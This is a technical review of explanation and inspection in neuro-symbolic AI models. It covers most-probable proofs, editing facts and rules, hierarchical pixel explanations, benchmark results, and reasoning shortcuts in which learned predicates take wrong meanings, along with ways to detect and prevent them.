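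The most likely proof and the most likely world can contradict each other. Suppose the car must stop for a red light, or for a pedestrian who is moving towards the road, and the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.4, "pedestrian" 0.6 and "moving" 0.6. The most likely proof is the red light, since 0.4 is more than 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. But the most likely world in which the car stops has a moving pedestrian and no red light (0.6 × 0.36 = 0.216), while the most likely world with a red light has a probability of 0.144. An interface that displays "the explanation" without specifying which kind could therefore show either of two incompatible explanations.

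Showing only the most probable proof can also hide another plausible cause. In De Raedt and Kimmig's version of the alarm program, Mary hears the alarm with probability 0.7. Her call can be proved through an earthquake, with probability 0.14, or through a burglary, with probability 0.07. The most probable proof includes only the earthquake, but the probability of a burglary given that Mary called is 36 per cent.

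Finding these explanations takes little extra machinery. *Inference and learning in probabilistic logic programs* notes that knowledge compilation gives the exact most probable explanation. The circuit takes the maximum at each "or" instead of adding. For the driving rule, it compares 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 with 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and keeps the first. Because taking a maximum can't count anything twice, the branches of an "or" don't have to be mutually exclusive, as they usually do.

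### Changing a fact, then a rule

Now suppose the engineer looks at the image and finds that the "red light" is a shop sign. She sets the fact to false and recomputes:

P(stop) = 1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.2

The remaining 0.2 comes entirely from the possible pedestrian. If the car stops only above 0.5, it would have driven on at 0.2, so the misread sign caused the stop. The same correction has no effect on a network trained with a semantic loss, and in a concept bottleneck model its effect depends on the learned weights.

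The rule can produce further corrections. Suppose the engineer knows that there was no red light and that the car was right to stop. Of the three worlds with "stop", only the one with a pedestrian and no red light remains, so the probability of a pedestrian rises from 0.2 to 1. Her two observations and the rule together give a pedestrian label that can train the network.

Next she adapts the system for an ambulance, which may pass red lights but must still stop for pedestrians. She deletes one of the program's two rules and keeps the other:

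```
stop :- pedestrian.
```

With the original outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, the probability of "stop" is again 0.2. The network needs no retraining. Unlike the first edit, which corrected one image, this one applies to every image. Engineers who have stored the concept values from past drives can recompute those decisions under the new rule and review the ones that change before an ambulance uses the rule.

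The new rule also depends more heavily on "pedestrian". At a red light, the old rule gave "stop" regardless of what the network predicted about pedestrians, so mistakes in that prediction did no harm. In the ambulance, the same mistakes can change whether it stops. Evidence that the old system worked therefore doesn't automatically apply to the new one.

### From the conclusion down to the pixels

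A proof ends at facts such as "red light", which come out of the network unexplained. Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, continue the explanation down to the pixels. They start from a strict definition. For an input v that a classifier κ assigns to class c, an abductive explanation is a minimal set X of features that guarantees the class, whatever values the other features take:

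for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c

A set of features is minimal if removing any one of them breaks the guarantee. Applying this definition directly to a whole neuro-symbolic system would mean searching over every pixel of every image, so the method explains the reasoning layer first and then the network.

In their worked example, the system sees six handwritten binary digits and has to decide whether the first three form a larger number than the last three. The digits are 000 and 101, so the answer is no. The steps are as follows:

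1. The network reads each image separately and outputs 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1.
2. The explainer assumes the opposite of the answer, that the first number is larger. This contradicts the six digits taken together.
3. A solver finds the smallest group of digits that still contradicts the assumption. Two are enough: the first number starts with 0, so it is at most 3, and the second starts with 1, so it is at least 4.
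4. The other four digits need no explanation. For each of the two that remain, the explainer goes through the pixels and tries to release them one at a time.
5. A program that verifies neural networks checks whether any values of the released pixels could change the network's reading of the digit. If none could, the pixel stays released. Otherwise it becomes part of the explanation.

The result is a set of pixels in two of the six images. As long as those pixels keep their values, the system will answer "no", even if every other pixel changes. The order in step 4 affects which pixels are in the set. Paul and colleagues try dark pixels and those near the edge first, so that the explanation falls on the pen strokes.

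For the driving rule, if the network outputs a red light and no pedestrian, the third step keeps only "red light". But the method assumes a separate input for each network output, and the driving predicates all take the same image. Combining the pixels for two predicates would still guarantee the decision, but the combined set might no longer be minimal, because some pixels could serve both. The method also ignores the probabilities of the network's final choices, so a "red light" with probability 0.51 gets the same symbolic explanation as one with probability 0.99.

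Paul and colleagues tested the approach with Scallop programs on three kinds of task: comparing binary numbers, checking whether a string of handwritten digits fits a pattern, and finding the length of the shortest path through a grid with ghosts. They also trained ordinary convolutional networks on the same tasks for comparison. On the ten-digit patterns, the neuro-symbolic model reached 99.8 per cent test accuracy and the convolutional network reached 96.7 per cent. On the grid, the figures were 100 and 89.2 per cent.

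They also used SHAP, a common method that estimates how much each feature contributed to an output but guarantees nothing. The table gives the average share of pixels in an explanation and the average time to compute it:

| Method | Pixels, digit patterns | Time | Pixels, grid | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, guaranteed for any change to other pixels | 18% | 2 min 42 s | 16% | 8 min 13 s |
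| Hierarchical, guaranteed for limited changes only | 9% | 2 min 18 s | 10% | 10 min 4 s |
| Hierarchical, with SHAP for the network | 20% | 1 s | 17% | 1 s |
| SHAP on the whole neuro-symbolic model | 6% | 25 min 53 s | 5% | 20 h 46 min |
| SHAP on the convolutional network | 57% | 10 s | 70% | 5 min 14 s |

Most of the benefit comes from explaining the rules first. On average, that step left about three of the ten digits and four or five of the 25 grid cells to explain. Without it, SHAP always spread its explanations over every digit and cell. SHAP's explanations of the whole neuro-symbolic model were the shortest, but Paul and colleagues say they make no sense because the pixels are scattered across images that have nothing to do with the answer. They based this judgment on looking at examples and did not test whether the explanations helped anyone.

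The comparison with convolutional networks is uneven. Those networks were too large for the verifier to finish in a reasonable time, so they were explained only with SHAP, while the neuro-symbolic digit reader had just two hidden layers of ten units each. Part of this difference in size may come from the method, since splitting a task into small perceptual steps helps keep networks small, as Paul and colleagues argue. But recognising pedestrians in traffic takes a much larger network than telling a 0 from a 1.

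Even a guaranteed explanation shows only that certain pixels are enough for the network to output 1. It doesn't show how the network calculates the 1 from those pixels, or that they would persuade a person. Marra and colleagues suggest other tools for studying that calculation, such as tracing circuits inside the network. The symbolic half of the explanation does show how the program reasoned, because it contains the rules that the program ran.

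### What inspection found in practice

Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, tested whether these systems are also more dependable. For each task, they trained two models with the same kind of base network, one with a Scallop program on top and one neural throughout. They measured accuracy, calibration, resistance to corrupted and deliberately altered inputs, and, for speech, differences between groups of users. They did not measure interpretability. They counted a model as more interpretable if it had readable intermediate values and a trace, so the neuro-symbolic models were more interpretable by definition.

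The table shows accuracy and attack success, which is the share of a model's accuracy that an attacker destroys by making small changes to the inputs. The ranges cover Scallop models that kept different numbers of proofs:

| Task | Accuracy, neural | Accuracy, Scallop | Attack success, neural | Attack success, Scallop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding five digits | 28.3% | 96.3–96.8% | 99.1% | 10.4–11.3% |
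| Counting 3s and 4s among five digits | 97.5% | 98.1–98.5% | 31.4% | 7.1–9.0% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 77.2% | 70.8–71.5% | 97.2% | 94.3–97.3% |
| Leaves (LEAF-ID) | 86.3% | 80.9–85.0% | 60.0% | 67.9–78.6% |
| Spoken words (Common Voice) | 86.2% | 84.8–87.7% | 66.4% | 81.0–86.9% |
| Connected dots (Pathfinder) | 72.6% | 72.7–73.4% | 71.3% | 97.1–99.0% |

The reasoning layer helped most where the task was arithmetic. On adding three digits, with only 5 per cent of the training data, the Scallop model reached 91.7 per cent accuracy and the neural model 17.8 per cent. Of the two tasks with digits, counting 3s and 4s is the fairer test because both models learned it well, and the attacks still did three to four times as much damage to the neural model as to the Scallop model.

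On the next three tasks there was little or no advantage. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the rules defined ten classes through concepts such as "has wings" and "is transportation". The Scallop models were less accurate and less well calibrated than the neural model, and with 5 per cent of the data they fell further behind, at 30.1 per cent against 41.1. One weakness is that the rules describe features that the photograph may not show. An aeroplane "has wheels" even when they are folded away in flight. On leaves, where the concepts were visible features such as shape and texture, the neural model was still slightly more accurate and more resistant to attack.

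In the speech task, the program recognised words from their sounds. Calibration was worse, and the attacks did more damage. The best result was a smaller accuracy gap between the majority and minority groups of speakers, which fell from 6.5 points to 2.6, but only in the model that kept the most proofs. The model that kept the fewest had a gap of 11.2 points.

The clearest evidence that a reasoning layer helps inspection comes from Pathfinder, a task that involves deciding whether a line connects two dots in a small image. The network output the positions of the dots and the connections between neighbouring pixels, and the program then searched for a path. Its accuracy was about the same as the neural model's, so the score alone wouldn't have revealed a problem. Richards and colleagues found one when they plotted the network's dots and connections over the images and saw that they didn't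 match. The network had learned to output the same small circuit in the same place for every image, and to encode its answer by switching a single dot on or off. This is a reasoning shortcut, since the program followed its rules but the facts it received had nothing to do with the lines.

This is an advantage over an ordinary network, which reports no dots to plot. Richards and colleagues also connect the shortcut to the model's weakness under attack. The attacks reduced the Scallop models' accuracy to about 1 or 2 per cent and the neural model's to about 21 per cent. If the whole answer depends on one dot, an attacker plausibly needs to change very little. But Richards and colleagues had no Scallop model that solved Pathfinder properly for comparison. The leaf and speech models were also easier to attack than their neural counterparts, although no shortcut was reported for them, so the program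 itself may account for some of the difference.

Pathfinder was also unusually easy to inspect, because each predicate referred to a particular pixel and a single plot could show thousands of them at their positions in the image. A predicate such as "pedestrian" gives one number for a whole image. Someone has to compare that number with the image, across enough images to see a pattern, to find out that the predicate responds to something other than pedestrians.

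## Whether the predicates mean what their names say

In the Pathfinder task, the Scallop program applied its rules correctly to dots and connections that had nothing to do with the line in the image. Training on labels alone allows this because many rules give correct answers with more than one set of predicates. This is the main objection to the claim that a reasoning layer makes a system easier to inspect, since proofs, traces and corrections all rely on the predicates meaning what their names say.

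In a neuro-symbolic model, "pedestrian" is only a name for one of the network's outputs. The driving rule treats "pedestrian" and "red light" identically, so swapping the two names before training would not change the training loss. People used to logic programs can easily overlook this problem, because in a logic program a predicate means whatever its author used it to mean. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues warn that people are likely to expect the same of a neuro-symbolic model.

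### What counts as a reasoning shortcut

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a case in which the concept extractor reaches the highest likelihood any extractor could reach on the training set, but its concepts differ from the true ones.

The condition on likelihood excludes models that only need more training. If a model gets both its concepts and its labels wrong, more examples or a better optimiser may fix both. A reasoning shortcut already has the highest possible likelihood on the training data, so no other solution would score better on the training objective. The better-known kind of shortcut, in which a classifier relies on an accidental feature such as a watermark or the text printed on an x-ray, usually comes from a bias in the data. Reasoning shortcuts, however, can occur even when the training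 data contain every possible combination of concepts.

To count them, it helps to ignore the pixels and consider only which concepts are truly present and which ones the network outputs. A reading α is a function from the true concept values g to the predicted ones, and the intended reading leaves every value unchanged. If β is the function by which the rules turn concepts into a label, a reading fits the training data perfectly when

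β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g that occurs in training

The number of shortcuts is the number of readings that meet this condition, minus one for the intended reading. It depends on the rules, the combinations in the data, the readings the network can learn, and the training objective. An objective that measured more than the label would add conditions.

### Three cases

Suppose the training data contain only two kinds of example, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and the same network classifies each digit separately. Marconato and colleagues point out that the network could classify 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. It would still get both sums right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, despite misclassifying every digit. Altogether, 60 ways of classifying the four digits fit the sums. The 4 can be classified as any of the ten digits, which determines the 5, and the 3 as any digit from 0 to 5,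 which determines the 2. Some of these merge digits, for example by classifying both 2 and 5 as 4. The label loss doesn't penalise such a merger, but an objective that also required the network to reconstruct the images would.

Two more examples remove all 59 shortcuts. If 5 + 5 = 10 is in the data, the network must read a 5 correctly, because no other digit gives 10 when doubled. It must then read the 4 as 4 to get 4 + 5 = 9. Adding 3 + 5 = 8 forces the correct reading of 3, which in turn forces that of 2. In general, a pair of equal digits determines how the network must read that digit, since every digit has a different double. The full digit-addition data contain all ten such pairs, so with a shared digit network, only the intended reading gets every sum right.

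**The driving rule.** Here the data can be complete and the shortcuts remain. The table lists what the extractor can output in each situation without getting a label wrong:

| On the road | Label | Outputs that give the right label |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Drive on | Neither |
| Red light only | Stop | Red light, pedestrian or both |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Red light, pedestrian or both |
| Both | Stop | Red light, pedestrian or both |

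There are 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to choose one output per row, and only one is intended. Another swaps the two concepts, and a third outputs "red light" for anything that requires a stop and never outputs "pedestrian". In general, a label that fits M combinations of concepts multiplies the count by Mᴹ. If the model also has a "green light" concept, which the rule does not use, six combinations lead to "stop" and two to "drive on", so the count rises to 6⁶ × 2² = 186,624.

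**Parity.** In this example, the images are again pairs of digits and one network classifies each digit separately, but the label gives only whether the sum is odd or even. A reading fits if it keeps every even digit even and every odd digit odd, or if it swaps even and odd for every digit. In either case, each of the ten digits has five possible values, so 2 × 5¹⁰ = 19,531,250 readings fit every label, compared with one when the label is the sum itself. Pairs of equal digits no longer help, because their sum is even under any reading.

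These counts are not probabilities, because training doesn't pick a reading at random. Some readings are probably much easier for a network to learn than others, and the easiest may not be the intended one. For parity, a network that outputs 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit has to tell apart only two groups of images instead of ten.

### Why unlimited data may not help

Marconato and colleagues show that if a model's fixed rules send different concept values to the same label, the intended concept extractor is not identifiable, meaning that maximum likelihood cannot single it out even with infinitely many examples.

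The proof builds a second extractor that is just as good as the correct one:

1. A model reaches maximum likelihood exactly when its label probabilities match the true ones on all inputs that can occur.
2. Take two different concept values that lead to the same label, such as "pedestrian only" and "red light only".
3. Start with the correct extractor, and change its output from "pedestrian only" to "red light only" on every image that shows a pedestrian and no red light.
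4. The rules still give "stop" for those images, so every label probability stays the same. The new extractor therefore also reaches maximum likelihood, but its concepts are wrong.

Collecting more images doesn't break the tie, because step 3 applies to the new images too.

The result depends on three assumptions. First, the true concepts must contain everything in the image that matters for the label, and the labels must obey the rules. Second, the network must be able to represent any function from images to concepts. Third, whenever the concepts are certain, the model's reasoning layer must give the same label as the true rules. Counting the shortcuts exactly also requires that each image determines its true concepts and that each combination of concepts determines a single label.

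Real driving data break some of these assumptions. For example, a van may hide a pedestrian, or a driver may stop for a stop sign that the rule doesn't mention. Such cases make the exact counts less reliable, but they don't make better concepts more likely, since labels that the rule can't explain can distort the concepts further. The assumption about the network is easier to challenge, because real networks learn some functions more easily than others. The theorem shows only that the likelihood doesn't favor the intended concepts, so a network that more easily learns to separate pedestrians from traffic lights might learn those concepts anyway.

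Every model that reaches maximum likelihood has the intended concepts if two conditions hold. First, the task must have no shortcuts of the kind counted above, in which each true combination of concepts always produces the same predicted one. Second, the reasoning layer must satisfy extremality, which means that if two combinations lead to different labels, dividing the probability between them leaves every label less certain than the most certain label either would give alone. DeepProbLog and the semantic loss satisfy extremality, as do Logic Tensor Networks with suitable fuzzy operators.

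Changing the logic doesn't remove these shortcuts. In an appendix to their 2023 study, Marconato and colleagues show that DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks have the same shortcuts, because all three agree with ordinary logic when the concepts are certain.

The two methods can differ when the concepts are uncertain, but they have the same problem in the driving example. Suppose an image shows a pedestrian, and the label "stop" leaves open which of the two concepts, pedestrian or red light, is present. Predictions that reflected this uncertainty would give each concept a middling probability. But DeepProbLog treats the two predicates as independent, so with 0.5 for each it gives "stop" a probability of only 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The product "or" of Logic Tensor Networks also gives 0.75. In both methods, raising either concept to 1 raises the value of "stop" to 1. Training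 therefore favors a confident choice even when the labels contain no evidence for it, so a "red light" score of 0.99 in the log doesn't show that the predicate has the right meaning.

### When labels are enough

Results from learning theory specify when low label error does guarantee good concepts. The overview by Marconato and colleagues covers three sets of them.

Yang and colleagues (2024) use the average number of concept combinations that a label rules out to measure how much the labels reveal. Under the driving rule, "drive on" rules out three of the four combinations and "stop" rules out only one, so the average is 2 if the two labels are equally common. The maximum is 3, reached when every label leaves exactly one combination. If the average is below the maximum and the network can represent any function, some extractor has no label error but an unboundedly large concept loss, which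 agrees with the identifiability result.

Wang and colleagues (2023) obtain a more encouraging result by restricting the network. They assume that an input consists of k parts, such as k digit images, and that the same classifier processes each part separately. They also require that when all k concepts have the same value, each such value gives a different label. Under these assumptions, the concept error is at most proportional to the k-th root of the label error, and the number of training examples that guarantees a concept error of at most ε grows roughly as 1/εᵏ. Halving the permitted concept error therefore takes about four times as many examples for sums of two digits and about sixteen times as many for sums of four.

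Digit addition satisfies the condition, but parity does not. When a rule fails it, a classifier can predict every label correctly while misidentifying every concept. The condition concerns only the rule, so the data must also include the pairs in which both digits are the same. The two-example training set above uses ordinary addition but has 59 shortcuts because it never pairs a digit with itself.

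He and Li (2025) treat the training set as a puzzle in which the unknowns are the meanings of the network's outputs. The concepts are learnable if and only if the puzzle has a single solution. If it has several, the concept error that remains with unlimited data depends on how much the solutions differ.

### How hard it is to check a task

The puzzle consists of the rules and the labels, so it should be possible to look for other solutions before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) studies how difficult this is, mostly for one-to-one readings, which use every concept name exactly once.

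In the opening example from Takemura and colleagues, a network has to attach the names 0, 1, 2 and 3 to four kinds of image. The only rules are that the first and last kinds add up to 3, and that the middle two do as well. Of the 24 one-to-one ways to attach the names, eight satisfy both rules. An engineer might look for such ambiguity by checking whether any two names can be swapped without breaking a rule. Takemura and colleagues prove that the absence of such swaps is necessary but not sufficient for a task to be free of shortcuts. Suppose there are three kinds of image, and each kind's number must be one more than the previous kind's, with 0 following 2. Then 0, 1, 2 is a solution, and so are 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1, even though swapping any two names in a solution breaks a rule.

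The main theorem of Takemura and colleagues is that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. Problems in coNP have short proofs when the answer is no, and here a single shortcut is enough, since it can be quickly checked against the rules. No short proof is known that works for every task without shortcuts. To prove the theorem, they turn any logical formula into a task whose shortcuts correspond to the assignments that make the formula true. Proving that the task has no shortcuts is then as hard as proving that the formula has no such assignments. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as the weighted model counting that DeepProbLog needs.

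These are worst-case results, and some practical tasks are easy. The same paper reports searches on eight tasks from rsbench, a benchmark suite that Bortolotti and colleagues released in 2024 for studying reasoning shortcuts and concept quality. Its tasks cover arithmetic with handwritten digits, visual logic and driving. The suite also includes a tool that estimates the number of shortcuts in a task. On each of the eight tasks, the search by Takemura and colleagues took about half a second or less and stopped if it found 10,000 solutions:

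| Task | Network outputs | Shortcuts, any reading | Shortcuts, one-to-one only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Kandinsky (visual logic) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| CLE4EVR (visual logic) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

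MNIST-Half is small enough to check by hand. Its digits run from 0 to 4, and its examples are 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The 0 and the 1 have only one reading, but a network could classify 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2, and still get every sum right. Both readings give two different digits the same label, so neither is one-to-one. An ordinary digit classifier doesn't have to be one-to-one, so the larger counts are more relevant to a standard DeepProbLog model.

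The last four rows are weaker evidence than they look, because the search used only two to eight artificial examples for those tasks and, for Kandinsky, also a reduced set of concepts. A full training set could rule out many of the shortcuts the search found. A zero in the table is conclusive, because more examples can only remove shortcuts, but "at least 10,000" does not measure how ambiguous the real driving data are.

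### Correct labels with wrong concepts

The theory does not determine how often training ends in a shortcut. Marconato and colleagues tested this in 2023 experiments with DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks. For the semantic loss, they used a version in which a neural layer predicts the label from the concepts.

The first experiment removed perception. The network received three bits as input and had to output three bits, but the label showed only whether the number of 1s was odd or even. The training data contained all eight possible inputs. An ideal network would copy its input. Marconato and colleagues trained each system repeatedly until they had 30 models with near-perfect likelihood, and all of them had learned a shortcut.

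On ordinary digit addition with all 100 pairs of digits, 96.7 per cent of the near-perfect DeepProbLog models learned shortcuts, as did 82.9 per cent of the semantic-loss models and all the Logic Tensor Networks. DeepProbLog's earlier success on the same task used a different network. Here, the extractor could use both images to decide on each digit, so it could output any pair with the right sum. By the counting rule above, about 5 × 10⁷⁸ readings fit. When Marconato and colleagues made the models process each digit separately, the share of shortcuts fell to zero for all three systems. The good digit recognisers in the original experiments therefore depended heavily on the shared network, and the addition rule alone would not have been enough.

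Separate processing stops working when the data leave out too many combinations. The next experiments kept it and restricted the training pairs. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the network saw only 16 of the 100 pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. Even and odd digits can then exchange meanings without changing any sum in the data, in the way that 4 + 8 and 3 + 9 both make 12. In MNIST-AddMul, the network saw only three pairs and learned either their sums or their products. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100:

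| Task | DeepProbLog: labels | Concepts | Semantic loss: labels | Concepts | Logic Tensor Networks: labels | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of even or odd pairs | 85.1 | 0.1 | 99.3 | 0.2 | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Sums of three pairs | 68.1 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 |
| Products of three pairs | 100.0 | 37.6 | 100.0 | 76.1 | 98.1 | 78.1 |

The concept scores near zero are lower than guessing would produce. In the models with high label scores, the network had learned to distinguish the digits well enough to get the sums right but had attached the wrong names to them. Even the models with scores of 76.1 and 78.1 for products always misclassified one of the digits.

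DeepProbLog's results don't fit the definition of a shortcut, because its label scores of 85.1 and 68.1 fall short of the best possible solution. Poor training may explain part of these results. The semantic loss gives clearer evidence of a shortcut, with label scores above 99 and concept scores close to zero on both addition tasks. Marconato and colleagues also followed the common practice of choosing training settings by label performance on held-out data, which can't favour the intended concepts over a shortcut that predicts the same labels.

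### The driving data

For a more realistic test, Marconato and colleagues used the full version of BDD-OIA, which has images of real driving scenes, 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions. The rules cover safety constraints, such as not moving forward when the car has to stop, and relations between concepts, such as the road being clear only if there is no obstacle. The researchers tested only DeepProbLog because it is the only one of the three systems that guarantees its outputs obey the rules.

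| Model | Labels (F1) | Concepts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| DeepProbLog, with concept labels as well | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Concept bottleneck model with extra unnamed concepts | 70.8 | 62.1 |

The model with the highest label score in the table has by far the lowest concept score. For some actions, it mapped every real combination of concepts to the same predicted combination, so its log would look the same whatever the reason for the action. Over ten runs, its label score had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, while its concept score had one of 6.2. Monitoring only the actions would therefore not have shown how much the concepts varied between runs.

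Shortcuts explain only part of the gap between the concept score of 39.4 and a perfect score. Even with concept labels, the score only reached about 60, because the scenes are difficult and some of the annotations are poor. The 21-point difference between the two DeepProbLog models is a better estimate of what was lost by training on actions alone. The score of 71.4 on action labels is far from the optimum that the definition requires, so the theory applies only approximately. The result still supports the practical concern, since adding concept labels made the predicates much more accurate but slightly reduced accuracy on actions.

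### What happens to the explanation

Suppose the driving model has learned to output "red light" for anything that requires a stop. A pedestrian steps onto a road with no traffic lights, and the network returns 0.95 for "red light" and 0.05 for "pedestrian". The rule gives "stop" a probability of 1 − 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.95, and the car stops. The most likely proof consists of the single fact "red light". This proof accurately reflects the calculation, even though there is no red light on the road.

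Correcting a fact can make the system's decision worse. An engineer who reviews the image sees no red light and sets that fact to false, as she did with the shop sign in the earlier example. Her correction is accurate, but it lowers the probability of "stop" to 0.05, and the system would have driven towards the pedestrian. To get the right decision, she would also have to notice that "pedestrian" is wrong, and nothing in the trace gives her a particular reason to check it.

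Changing the rule is even more dangerous. Marconato and colleagues consider an ambulance like the one described earlier. With the rule `stop :- pedestrian.` and the same concept extractor, the probability of stopping for the pedestrian is only 0.05. The original system could still have passed every test of its driving decisions, because the failure appears only when the rule treats red lights and pedestrians differently.

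The same problem affects formal verification, which uses automated reasoning to prove that a system has some property. An engineer might want to prove that the car always stops when there is a pedestrian. Marconato and colleagues point out in their overview that such a proof depends on a trained network to define "pedestrian". If the network's output doesn't respond to pedestrians, the proof can be valid and still provide no assurance about them.

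### The reply: accuracy and consistency survive

Marconato and colleagues stress that reasoning shortcuts don't matter if the only goal is to predict accurate labels that obey the rules. By definition, a shortcut reaches the same likelihood on the training data as the intended solution. Systems that apply the rules at run time, such as DeepProbLog, also still produce labels consistent with the rules, whatever the concepts mean. A company that needs only the stop-or-go decision is unaffected if "red light" also covers pedestrians, provided the roads are like those in the training data and the rule never changes.

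This is a good defence of neuro-symbolic models as predictors, but it doesn't support the claim that they are easier to inspect, because it applies only when the model is used for prediction, the one use that never relies on the predicates' names.

The remaining disagreement is about how common shortcuts are. Marconato and colleagues concede that it is hard to gauge how often they occur in real applications, although they cite many cases in standard benchmarks. Several of the tasks above leave out most combinations of concepts or use labels that carry very little information, and a richer task might allow fewer shortcuts. Processing each digit separately already removes the shortcuts from ordinary addition, and labels for some of the concepts can help where the input is harder to divide. But a developer can't assume that a task is safe because the model predicts its labels accurately, since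 a shortcut can predict them exactly as accurately as the intended solution.

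## Ways to detect and prevent wrongly learned predicates

Reasoning shortcuts don't show up in label scores on familiar data, but they sometimes do in scores on combinations left out of training. Suppose a network trained only on pairs of two even or two odd digits has learned to read 4 as 3, 8 as 9 and 9 as 8. It gets 4 + 8 right, because 3 + 9 is also 12, but it reads 4 + 9 as 3 + 8 and answers 11. This test can't catch a network that swaps "pedestrian" and "red light" in the driving rule. The network gives the right answer for all four combinations, so someone has to look at the concepts to find that kind of error.

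### Checking a trained model

The most direct check is to label the concepts in some test images and compare the labels with the network's outputs. A confusion matrix, which counts how often the network outputs each value for each true value, shows which concepts it mixes up. The labelled set can be small if it contains the right images. For example, a "red light" predicate that also responds to pedestrians is correct on every image with a red light, so the set needs images with a pedestrian and no red light. If the predicate fails on one in ten of those, a sample of 30 has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one failure.

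Marconato and colleagues also describe a measure called concept collapse, which is 1 − p/m, where m is the number of concept combinations in the data and p is the number that the network ever outputs. A driving network that outputs "red light" for anything requiring a stop uses only two of the four combinations of its two concepts, so its collapse is 0.5. Low collapse is only weak evidence of good concepts, because a network that swaps the two concepts still uses all four combinations and scores 0, the same as a perfect one.

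Developers can check for shortcuts without concept labels by training several models to high label accuracy and comparing the concepts they learn. If the task has no shortcuts, all models that reach the optimum must learn the same concepts, so disagreement between such models reveals a shortcut. Agreement doesn't rule one out, because the models may all have learned the same easy but wrong concepts.

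### Checking the task before training

Developers can also look for alternative readings before training, but they can rarely list them all by hand. With k yes-or-no concepts there are 2ᵏ combinations of values, and a reading can map each combination to any of the 2ᵏ, which gives (2ᵏ) to the power 2ᵏ readings. That is 256 for two concepts and almost 17 million for three.

The rsbench counting tool, countrss, represents each reading as a grid of zeros and ones. It turns the rules and training examples into a formula that is satisfied only by readings that fit them, and an approximate model counter estimates the number of solutions. To keep the formula manageable, countrss covers only networks that process the concepts separately, so it can miss shortcuts that a less restricted network could learn.

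Takemura and colleagues use a logic solver to check only whether any reading other than the intended one satisfies the constraints. If the solver finds none, the task has no shortcuts among the readings it searched, which by default are the one-to-one readings. If it finds one, a repair procedure picks a kind of image that the shortcut misreads, adds a constraint that assigns that kind its correct value, and searches again.

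In one example with four kinds of image, eight readings fit. Fixing the first kind as 0 forces the last to be 3, since the two must add up to 3, and leaves only two readings, (0, 1, 2, 3) and (0, 2, 1, 3). Fixing the second kind as 1 then leaves only the intended reading. If there are k shortcuts (unintended readings that fit) and r possible values, at least log(k + 1)/log r answers are needed, rounded up, which is two here. The repair always finishes within k rounds, but it may add more constraints than necessary. Finding the smallest set is NP-hard in a more general version of the problem.

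In practice, adding the constraint "images of the second kind show a 1" means giving the network a concept label, so the procedure mainly helps developers choose which few labels to collect. It also assumes that the network treats all images of one kind alike, which may not be true when it learns from real photographs.

### Labelling the concepts

Concept supervision adds a term to the training loss that penalises wrong concepts. In the earlier driving experiment, it raised DeepProbLog's concept score by about 21 points. It guarantees correct concepts only if people label every combination of them, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and misclassify the others. The driving data have 21 yes-or-no concepts, so there are about two million possible combinations. Processing objects separately helps, since a digit labelled in one pair is then labelled in all pairs. In a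 street scene, however, another system must find the objects first, and that system also makes mistakes.

Adding rules takes less work when suitable rules exist. Marconato and colleagues suggest adding a rule to the driving model that red and green lights exclude each other. On an image with a pedestrian and a green light, the network can then no longer call the pedestrian a red light and also report the green light. It could still call the pedestrian a red light if it failed to report the green light, which the stopping rule ignores, so the new rule helps only if something else trains the "green light" predicate. For addition, there is no further true rule about sums to add, because the existing rule already defines them completely.

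### Several tasks with one extractor

A network can also learn two tasks that use the same concepts, so that a reading has to fit both sets of labels. For the driving model, each image could have one label for whether an ordinary car must stop and another for whether an ambulance must. The ambulance stops only for pedestrians, so its label determines "pedestrian". The model can then get "red light" wrong only on images that contain a pedestrian, which reduces the number of fitting readings from 27 to 4.

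Whether a second task rules out wrong readings of the digits depends on the task. Take the small training set with 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and add a label for whether the first digit is larger. Marconato and colleagues show that a network can still read 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. Labels for the sum, the product and the comparison together leave only the intended reading. Marconato and colleagues recommend adding the product instead of the comparison, and state that only the intended reading fits both the sums and the products, but in these two examples swapping 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, changes neither.

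Their survey of published tests reports that training on several tasks removed all shortcuts in digit arithmetic, and it lists no test on the driving data. Each extra task needs a full set of labels, and often no natural task separates the right concepts.

### Reconstruction and entropy

Two popular remedies, reconstruction and an entropy term, need no additional labels. Reconstruction adds a second network trained to reproduce the input from the concepts, which it can't do well if the extractor merges two digits. The entropy term encourages the extractor to use all concept values about equally often across a batch of images, much like the penalty that stopped DeepProbLog from classifying every digit as 0.

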